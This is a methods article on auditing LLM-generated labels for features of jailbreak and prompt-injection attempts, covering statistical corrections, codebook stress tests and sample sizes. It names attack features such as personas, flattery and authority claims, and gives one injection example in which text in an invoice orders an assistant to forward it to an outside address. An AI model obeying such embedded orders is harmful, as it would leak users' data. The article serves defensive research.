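Here "sampled" is 1 if a person labelled the prompt and 0 otherwise. The probability of selection is 0.05, so each error in the sample counts 20 times. A false alarm gets an adjusted label of 1 − 20 = −19, and a miss gets 0 + 20 = 20. All other prompts keep the model's label. The model's labels add up to 1,200. The 20 false alarms in the sample subtract 400 and the five misses add 100, which leaves 900, or 9% of the prompts. The average of the adjusted labels is right, although a label of −19 has no meaning for a single prompt.

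Design-based supervised learning replaces the model's raw label in this formula with a second statistical model's prediction of the human label, based on the raw label and other information such as the prompt's length. The second model learns from the human sample, so the researchers split the sample into parts and predict the labels in each part with a version trained on the others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that if the same data train the predictor and measure its errors, the errors look too small and the confidence intervals come out too narrow. For the same reason, a team that revised its labelling prompt until the model's labels matched the 500 human labels would need a fresh human sample for the correction.

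### When the model's labels add noise

The correction removes bias however inaccurate the model is, but it improves precision only if the model is accurate enough. For a rare feature, the model has to be very accurate. Suppose the model in the example wrongly flagged the feature in 8% of prompts and missed it in 2%. It would still be 90% accurate, but the margin of error would be 2.7 points, worse than the 2.5 points from using the human labels alone.

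*PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected share = λ × model's share in all prompts + average of (human label − λ × model label) in the sample

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original correction. The researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest margin. For the 90% accurate model, that is about 0.44, which reduces the margin to 2.1 points. For the better model, a λ of about 0.66 reduces the margin slightly, to 1.7 points.

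### When the feature is the explanatory variable

Most prompt studies use the feature as an explanatory variable, but the discussion so far has treated it as the quantity to estimate. Egami and colleagues designed their original method for labelled outcomes and list this restriction as a limitation.

A comparison of two success rates is still easy to correct. Suppose that attacks in the same 10,000 prompts succeed 40% of the time with the feature and 20% without it, for a total of 2,180 successes. Most of the model's false alarms are failed attacks, and most of the prompts it misses are successful ones. If the sample happens to mirror the collection exactly, the correction works like this:

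| | Model labels | Errors in the sample | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with the feature | 1,200 | 20 false alarms, 5 misses | 1,200 − 400 + 100 = 900 |
| Successful attacks among them | 340 | 2 false alarms, 3 misses | 340 − 40 + 60 = 360 |
| Success rate with the feature | 28% | | 40% |
| Success rate without it | 21% | | 20% |

The uncorrected gap is 7 points with a margin of about 3, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 20. The corrected gap has a margin of about 11 points, narrower than the 15 points from the human labels alone. The interval is still wide because the correction depends on 25 errors that each count 20 times.

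Putting the adjusted labels straight into a regression as an explanatory variable gives a badly wrong answer. With one explanatory variable, regression divides the covariance of the feature and the outcome by the variance of the feature. The adjusted labels get the covariance right on average, but their variance is far too large, because the values −19 and 20 become 361 and 400 when squared. In this example the variance is about 1.03, compared with 0.08 for the true labels, so the regression would estimate a gap of about 1.6 points instead of 20. Using adjusted labels for the outcome doesn't cause this problem in a linear regression, because the formula for the coefficients never squares the outcome.

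The solution is to correct the equations behind the regression instead of the labels. Each prompt contributes an amount to those equations, and *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* gives the correction in this form:

corrected contribution = contribution with predicted label + (sampled ÷ probability) × (contribution with human label − contribution with predicted label)

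The software squares the human's 0 or 1 before it applies the factor of 20, so the variance comes out right.

There is also a simpler recipe, which Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, call predict-then-debias:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from model labels on the unsampled prompts + (coefficient from human labels − coefficient from model labels, both in the sample)

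In the example, this is about 7 + (20 − 7) = 20. Researchers can use their existing software, since they only run the same regression three times. Kluger and colleagues tested the method on a regression of house prices, with explanatory variables, such as the brightness of lights at night, predicted from satellite images. They had accurate values for 1,500 of 40,000 records. The predictions alone consistently overstated the coefficient for lights, and the accurate records alone gave very variable estimates. The combined estimate was right on average and varied less.

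They also warn against applying PPI++ directly in this situation. PPI++ finds coefficients by minimising a corrected measure of the regression's error. When the explanatory variables are predictions, that measure may not be bowl-shaped, so it may not have a single lowest point, and the usual confidence intervals are no longer reliable.

### Choosing which prompts people label

The sample can include some kinds of prompt at a higher rate than others. This helps when successful attacks are rare, as in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, where 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. A simple random sample of 500 would contain about 16 successes, far too few to correct a success rate. The researchers could instead draw 250 successes and 250 failures at random. Each labelled success would then represent about 35 attempts, and each labelled failure about 1,050. A single mislabelled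 failure would shift the totals a lot, so a larger sample of failures might be worth the extra labelling.

Farahat faced the same difficulty with job adverts. Most of the uncertainty in his corrected results came from the largest group of adverts that the model had not flagged as remote, where one human label could represent 300 adverts.

When many prompts share a template, researchers can draw whole templates at random. Kluger and colleagues describe how to calculate confidence intervals for samples drawn in clusters like this. When there are only 100 templates, as in the study by Pan and colleagues, labeling them all by hand and skipping the correction would be easier.

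A corrected coefficient can mix different effects if the feature helps some attacks more than others. In Farahat's data, the corrected pay gap of about 15% mixed a gap of about 13% for jobs that were already remote with one of 23% for jobs that weren't. He could separate the two because he corrected within groups of similar adverts. A study of personas could likewise find one effect for prompts that already use them and another for prompts that don't. Someone deciding which existing attacks to defend against needs the effect for prompts that already use personas.

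### What the tests found

Egami and colleagues report that uncorrected labels lead to substantial bias even when they are 80% to 90% accurate. In one simulation with 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

They also estimated how common various categories were in real datasets, using an older model, Flan-UL2, and 100 human labels. On misinformation, the model was 78% accurate and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 points. The correction removed nearly all the bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points with the correction and 5.0 for the human labels alone. The correction made the model's poor toxicity labels safe to use, but adding them barely improved the estimate.

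*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2025) presents confidence-driven inference, a method meant to get more from each human label. It uses the model's stated confidence in each label to give prompts with doubtful labels a higher chance of human review. The formula then divides by that chance, as before, and includes the PPI++ weight. In studies of politeness, views on global warming and political bias with GPT-4o, the method matched the precision of human labels alone while using at least 25% fewer of them.

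With 500 human labels, the method performed as if it had 30% to 319% more. A version that gave every item an equal chance of being selected for human labeling, and used no weight, ranged from a 17% loss to a 61% gain. Because the two versions differ in both selection and weighting, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the model's confidence. The method also needs confidence scores that track accuracy, which some models don't provide.

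The same study shows how uncorrected labels can mislead. GPT-4o agreed with people best on headlines about global warming, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet its labels alone suggested that words such as "expert" and "proven" were more common in headlines that treated warming as a serious concern, when the human labels showed the opposite.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two main methods, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. They ran regressions on four datasets, using labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. With 200, 1,000 and 5,000 expert labels, both methods came closer on average to the result from labelling everything by hand than the expert labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered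 inference. But on one dataset, about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and the expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The good results with 100 labels above were for simple shares, and a regression has more to estimate. All the regressions in the benchmark had the labelled variable as the outcome, so 200 is not a tested minimum for prompt features. A rare feature would probably need more labels.

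The choice of method still matters with newer models. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B with 300 to 500 human judgements per dataset. On hate speech and protest reports, plain prediction-powered inference with single-category labels gave larger errors than the human labels alone for all three models. Using the probability that the model gave to each category reduced the plain method's error by 3% to 21%. Design-based supervised learning with probabilities beat human labels alone in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

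On the protest reports, the uncorrected labels had the smallest errors because their bias was small and correcting it added more error than it removed. But on news sentences, Qwen's uncorrected probabilities had a typical error of 16.8 points, compared with 12.4 for human labels alone. Researchers need some human labels to tell which case they are in.

The extra noise also explains why corrections in the "LLM hacking" tests reduced false positives but missed more real differences. Ludwig and colleagues describe model labels as a way to amplify a human sample, and this evidence supports that view.

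*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* proposes replacing the human sample with combined labels from three or more models. This works only if the models' errors are independent after the analysis accounts for the true label and recorded properties of the text, such as its length and difficulty. Models often make the same mistakes, and for attack prompts the shared cause might be a trick that nobody has recorded. The method includes statistical checks of this assumption, but a human sample is safer when researchers can get one.

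### When the human labels are in doubt

All corrections that use human labels move the result towards what the human coders would have found if they had labelled every prompt. If the coders overcount a feature by 2 points, the corrected estimate will also be 2 points too high on average. If a prompt has two reasonable readings, the correction treats the coder's choice as the truth.

Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds for this second problem. Coders mark a prompt as ambiguous if either label is defensible under the codebook. The researchers then calculate the lowest and highest results that any labelling of the ambiguous prompts could produce.

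The lower bound on a share counts every ambiguous prompt as "no", and the upper bound counts every one as "yes". If 200 of 1,000 prompts are clearly manipulative, 700 clearly aren't, and 100 are ambiguous, the share of manipulative prompts is between 20% and 30%.

For a comparison of success rates, the extremes depend on the outcomes. Suppose attacks succeed with 40% of the clearly manipulative prompts, 25% of the clearly non-manipulative ones and 35% of the ambiguous ones. The gap is largest if every ambiguous prompt that succeeded counts as manipulative and every one that failed doesn't. It is smallest if the labels are the other way round. The table also shows a collection with twice as many ambiguous prompts:

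| Clearly manipulative | Clearly not | Ambiguous | Share manipulative | Gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 700 | 100 | 20% to 30% | 2 to 26 points |
| 180 | 620 | 200 | 18% to 38% | −9 to 36 points |

If 100 prompts are ambiguous, manipulative prompts do better under every defensible labelling, although their advantage could be tiny. If 200 are ambiguous, which group does better depends on how those prompts are labelled. These ranges don't include sampling error, which would widen them.

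Coders need to judge the ambiguity of only a random sample of prompts. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a first guess at whether a prompt is ambiguous, then use the coders' judgments to correct that guess with the same formula as for the adjusted label. They advise coders to mark a prompt as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reading, because a missed ambiguity makes the bounds too narrow.

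One study applied this method to 4,525 passages from United Nations speeches to see which countries present climate change as a security threat. People reviewed 200 passages and found 24 ambiguous. Design-based supervised learning and the uncorrected model labels both gave much more precise results than the bounds, which allow for other defensible readings of the ambiguous passages. But the bounds showed that those readings could reverse the direction of an estimated effect.

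The bounds become too wide to use when there are many ambiguous prompts relative to the prompts that clearly have the feature. If the feature is rare, a few ambiguous prompts can be enough. For example, if 50 of 1,000 prompts clearly have the feature and 20 are ambiguous, only 2% of the collection is in doubt, but the range for the gap could easily be 16 points wide. The bounds also reflect the worst case for every ambiguous prompt at once, which is unlikely. If the bounds include zero, a clearer codebook will usually help more than additional human labels, because more labels can't resolve an ambiguity in the definition.

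## How should a set of model labels be audited?

Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label social science data. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, 48 disregarded validation of the labels.

An audit of prompt labels needs several steps because each detects only some kinds of error. It should begin before the model labels the full collection, when changes are still easy to make and nobody knows the results.

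### Testing the codebook on people

Two coders each label a pilot sample of about 100 prompts without seeing each other's labels, a model's labels or the attack outcomes. They then compare labels, revise the codebook and label 100 new prompts. If they reused the old ones, they might agree only because they remembered the discussion.

Most of the pilot prompts should be chosen at random, but a feature that occurs in 5% of prompts would appear only about five times in 100 random prompts, so the researchers need to add some prompts that are likely to contain it. They can also include prompts on which candidate models disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

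The pilot tests only reliability, so an outside expert should check validity. In Liu and colleagues' study of teachers' messages, the expert could choose one set of codes or answer that both or neither were adequate. The "neither" option is worth copying because it lets the expert reject both labels when both are wrong.

### Does the model follow the codebook?

A model may label texts by the everyday meaning of a category's name and ignore the written definition. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed seven tests for this and related problems:

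| Test | What the researchers do | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Check that the model returns only labels from the codebook | It can't follow basic instructions |
| Definition recovery | Give it a definition word for word and ask for the label | It can't retrieve parts of the codebook |
| Codebook examples | Ask it to label the codebook's own examples | It can't retrieve parts of the codebook |
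| Category order | Reverse or shuffle the categories | Its labels depend on the order of the codebook |
| Exclusion rule | Add an arbitrary exception to a category | It ignores exceptions or reacts to irrelevant words |
| Generic names | Replace the category names with "LABEL_1" and so on | It relies on the names |
| Swapped names | Give each definition another category's name | It relies on the names |

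The first four tests need no human labels. The exclusion test uses a rule that a category doesn't apply to certain texts, such as those about elephants. The researchers have the model label the same text with and without a sentence about elephants, and with and without the rule. The model should withhold the label only when both the sentence and the rule are present.

Halterman and Keith tried the tests on a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, using four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the four did well on the first three tests, but all four gave different labels when the order of the categories changed. The researchers ran the last three tests on two of the models. Both did poorly on the exclusion rule and became less accurate when the category names were generic or swapped.

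Another experiment supports the idea that the models relied on names. One model's F1 score was 0.20 when it received only the category names and definitions, but 0.29 when it received only the names. With the full codebook it reached 0.53, short of the 0.7 that Halterman and Keith had hoped for. Training it on about 21,000 human-labelled texts raised the score to 0.82, but few prompt studies have that many human labels.

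These models are small and old, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones. The tests are still useful, particularly for features whose definition differs from everyday usage. For example, Pan and colleagues define "command tone" as imperative grammar. If changing that feature's name to "Feature 1" changes many labels, the model is probably responding to the word "command".

A model can rely on names and still be accurate if the name and the definition mean the same thing. Even if it passes all seven tests, it may misjudge difficult prompts, so the audit also needs human labels for real prompts.

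### Fixing the plan

Before labelling the full collection, the researchers write down the exact model version, the labelling prompt, the settings, how they will treat missing labels and which statistical analysis they will run. They also decide which results would make them drop a feature. A dated public copy lets readers check whether the researchers kept to the plan.

This prevents the researchers from adjusting the labels until a result looks right, but it does not make the labels accurate. If they change the labelling prompt after the audit, they need to audit a fresh sample.

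### How many prompts people need to label

The number of human labels required depends mostly on how rare the feature is. For a 95% margin of error d, the number of true cases needed to estimate sensitivity S is

n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) / d²

For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 139 true cases. If the feature occurs in 5% of prompts, coders would have to read about 2,800 random prompts to find that many.

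Sampling separately from the prompts labelled "yes" and "no" means that far fewer human labels are needed to estimate precision, because coders read more of the rare "yes" prompts. It does little to reduce the number needed to estimate sensitivity. Suppose 500 of 10,000 prompts have the feature, and the model finds 450 of them and raises 150 false alarms. The researchers would still need about 2,550 human labels to estimate sensitivity with a 5-point margin of error, because the 50 missed prompts are scattered among the 9,400 labelled "no".

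The saving is larger if they can predict where the misses are. They could ask a second model to flag any prompt that might conceivably have the feature. In this example, it flags 600 of the prompts that the first model labelled "no", including 40 of the 50 misses:

| Group | Prompts | Read by coders | Feature found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model says "yes" | 600 | 160 | 120 | 3.75 | 450 |
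| Only the second model flags it | 600 | 360 | 24 | 1.67 | 40 |
| Neither flags it | 8,800 | 880 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Each prompt's weight is the size of its group divided by the number of prompts that coders read from that group. The weighted sensitivity is 450 / 500, or 90%, with a margin of error of just under 5 points. This takes 1,400 human labels, half as many as a random sample would need. Without the weights, the estimate would be 120 / 145, or 83%, because the sample contains a much larger share of the cases the model missed than of the cases it found.

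The margin is approximate because coders found only one miss in the last group. If they had found none, the sensitivity estimate would be 92%, but the group could still contain about 37 misses, which would put sensitivity at about 85%. Researchers therefore can't skip the prompts that neither model flags.

Researchers should also sample successful and failed attacks separately, to check whether the labels' error rates differ between the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 15% for successful attacks and 5% for failed ones, as in the earlier example, they would need about 140 prompts without the feature from each group. Detecting a difference between 8% and 5% would take more than 1,000 from each. A small audit can therefore rule out only large differences, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the error rates are equal.

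The coders should see the prompts in random order, without the model's labels, the outcomes or the groups the prompts came from. This keeps a model's label or an attack's success from influencing their judgement, but it can't reveal mistakes they share with the model.

### Stress tests with known answers

A *minimal pair* is two prompts that differ in only one feature. Chang and colleagues use such pairs to illustrate the categories in their taxonomy. In the unconditional version of one attack, the attacker's text in an invoice is an order to forward the invoice to an outside address. In the conditional version, the order applies only if the user asks to pay the invoice.

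The model passes a pair only if it labels both versions correctly. A model that always answers "yes" would get half of the individual labels right but pass no pairs. The researchers also need pairs in which the feature stays the same and something else changes, such as the prompt's length or subject. These pairs show whether the model is reacting to a property that often accompanies the feature.

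If a model passes 60 out of 60 pairs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. Edited prompts also tend to be clearer than real ones, so the pass rate probably overstates how well the model labels the collection. Researchers can use some pairs to improve the labelling prompt before finalizing it, but they should test the final version on new pairs.

*Planted prompts* are prompts with known labels that researchers mix into the normal labelling run. For example, they could add a persona instruction to prompts that lack one, at random positions and in varied wording. A sample of 139 planted prompts gives the same 5-point margin of error on sensitivity as 2,800 random ones, and no one has to search for true cases. But the estimate applies only to personas like those the researchers wrote.

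Planting the same persona instructions in successful and failed attacks shows whether the model misses more personas in one group than in the other. Researchers can also see whether the model refuses any planted prompts or obeys them instead of labelling them.

Researchers can audit a model's labels with a *placebo feature*, which has no plausible effect on attack success and can be labeled exactly by a program, such as whether a prompt names a day of the week. The model labels the placebo along with the real features. The researchers then compare success rates for prompts with and without the placebo, using first the model's labels and then the program's. If only the model's labels show a difference, the model's errors are probably related to success. The program's labels are essential because days of the week might happen to be more common in successful attacks, which would produce a difference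 even if the model labeled every prompt correctly.

Failing this test is a serious warning, but passing it is only weak evidence about harder features, because a model may handle an easy placebo well and still make biased errors on flattery.

Finally, the researchers rerun the labelling and the analysis with other models and prompt wordings, all chosen in advance. Rerunning the same model with the same prompt tests only stability, which was high (kappas of 0.87 to 0.995) when Liu and colleagues ran four of their models twice. If the main finding changes with the model or wording, readers need to see the full range of results. Even if the finding stays the same, the models may share an error.

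### Could the model replace one of the coders?

An agreement score doesn't show whether a model is as good as another person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to test this with at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 random texts:

1. Leave out one person. For each text, compare how well that person and the model match the remaining people.
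2. Calculate the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, that reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.

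The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, which means at least two when there are three. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

They tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Within the dataset of skin-lesion photographs, every model tested passed on features involving colour but had trouble with shape. Nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

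The basic test works poorly for rare prompt features. Suppose three coders agree perfectly that 5 of 100 prompts contain flattery, and a model answers "no" every time. The model does at least as well as each coder on 95% of prompts, and each coder does at least as well as the model on 100%. That 5-point gap is within even the strictest suggested margin, so the model passes although it never finds the feature. Calderon and colleagues recognise the problem of uneven labels and suggest giving rare labels more weight.

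*AltRA-Test*, a successor from 2026, would catch this model. It replaces one person's label for each text with the model's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than a small margin. In the flattery example, alpha would drop from 1 to about 0.48. The method also works when different people label different texts.

The researchers ran this newer test on 18 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each model used its best prompting technique. The second figure is somewhat inflated because each model had several chances to pass. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, where the human alpha was 0.31.

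Both tests compare the model with human coders, so a model can pass more easily when the coders are weak. In simulations of the newer test, a model giving random labels could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Neither test checks for differential error, so a model can pass and still produce a false finding.

### An audit of 10,000 attack prompts

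Suppose a team has 10,000 attack prompts, of which 2,000 succeeded. It wants to study encoded text, personas, claims of authority, flattery and manipulative tone. A coder needs about two minutes to read a prompt and label all five features.

The team decides in advance to drop any feature if the coders' alpha in the second pilot round is below 0.7, or if the gap in success rates, after correction with human labels, has a margin of error above 10 percentage points. The alpha threshold is lenient, since Hayes and Krippendorff consider 0.76 modest.

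The first rule depends on agreement between people rather than the model's accuracy, because a correction can remove the model's errors but can't supply a clear definition. A team can therefore keep a feature that the model labels poorly if people agree on how to label it and the corrected result is precise enough.

In the second pilot round, alpha is 0.86 for personas, 0.79 for authority, 0.74 for flattery and 0.38 for manipulative tone. The team drops manipulative tone and uses a decoder to label encoded text. The model then labels personas, authority and flattery in the full collection.

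The team draws 500 successful and 500 failed attacks at random for the audit sample. It adds about 100 prompts that the model labelled as flattery or claims of authority, so that each of these labels has about 75 successes and 75 failures. One person labels the whole sample, and a second labels 300 of those prompts. For the replacement test, a third person labels 100 of the 300, chosen to match the mix of the whole collection.

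| Step | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Two coders, two rounds of 100 prompts, and five hours each on the codebook | 23 |
| Audit sample | 1,500 readings of 1,100 prompts | 50 |
| Settling disagreements | Two people, 60 prompts, five minutes each | 10 |
| Minimal pairs | 180 pairs, with five minutes to write each and two to check it | 21 |
| Total | | 104 |

One person would need about 333 hours to label all 10,000 prompts by hand. If there were only about 2,500 prompts, labelling them all by hand after the same pilot would take no longer than the audit, and the team wouldn't need the model.

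The audit is worth the time because it can correct an inflated effect, as it does for flattery. The model labels 771 prompts as flattery, and 34% of them succeed, compared with 19% of the rest. Based on the weighted human labels, an estimated 600 prompts contain flattery, and 30% of those succeed. The model wrongly flags 6% of successful attacks without flattery but only 2% of failed ones. Correcting for these errors reduces the gap from 15 points to 11, with a margin of about 6, so the team keeps flattery and reports the smaller effect.

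The model's estimated sensitivity for flattery is 85%, plus or minus about 9 points. The estimate is uncertain because the coders find only about 11 cases that the model missed. That is also too few for the team to say much about which kinds of flattery the model misses.

### What a paper should report

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their coders, report how well they agreed and justify the chosen margin. A study of prompt features should also let readers judge how labelling errors could affect its findings. Its paper should include:

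- the codebook, the full labelling prompt, the model version and settings, and every other combination the researchers tried
- exactly what text the model labelled, and how many distinct texts there were
- the number of missing labels, separately for successful and failed attacks
- who the coders were, what they could see, and their agreement on each feature before discussion
- how the researchers drew the audit sample, with the size and weight of each group
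- sensitivity, specificity and precision for each feature, with margins of error, for successful and failed attacks separately
- the results of the stress tests, and any features the researchers dropped and why
- the main findings with and without correction
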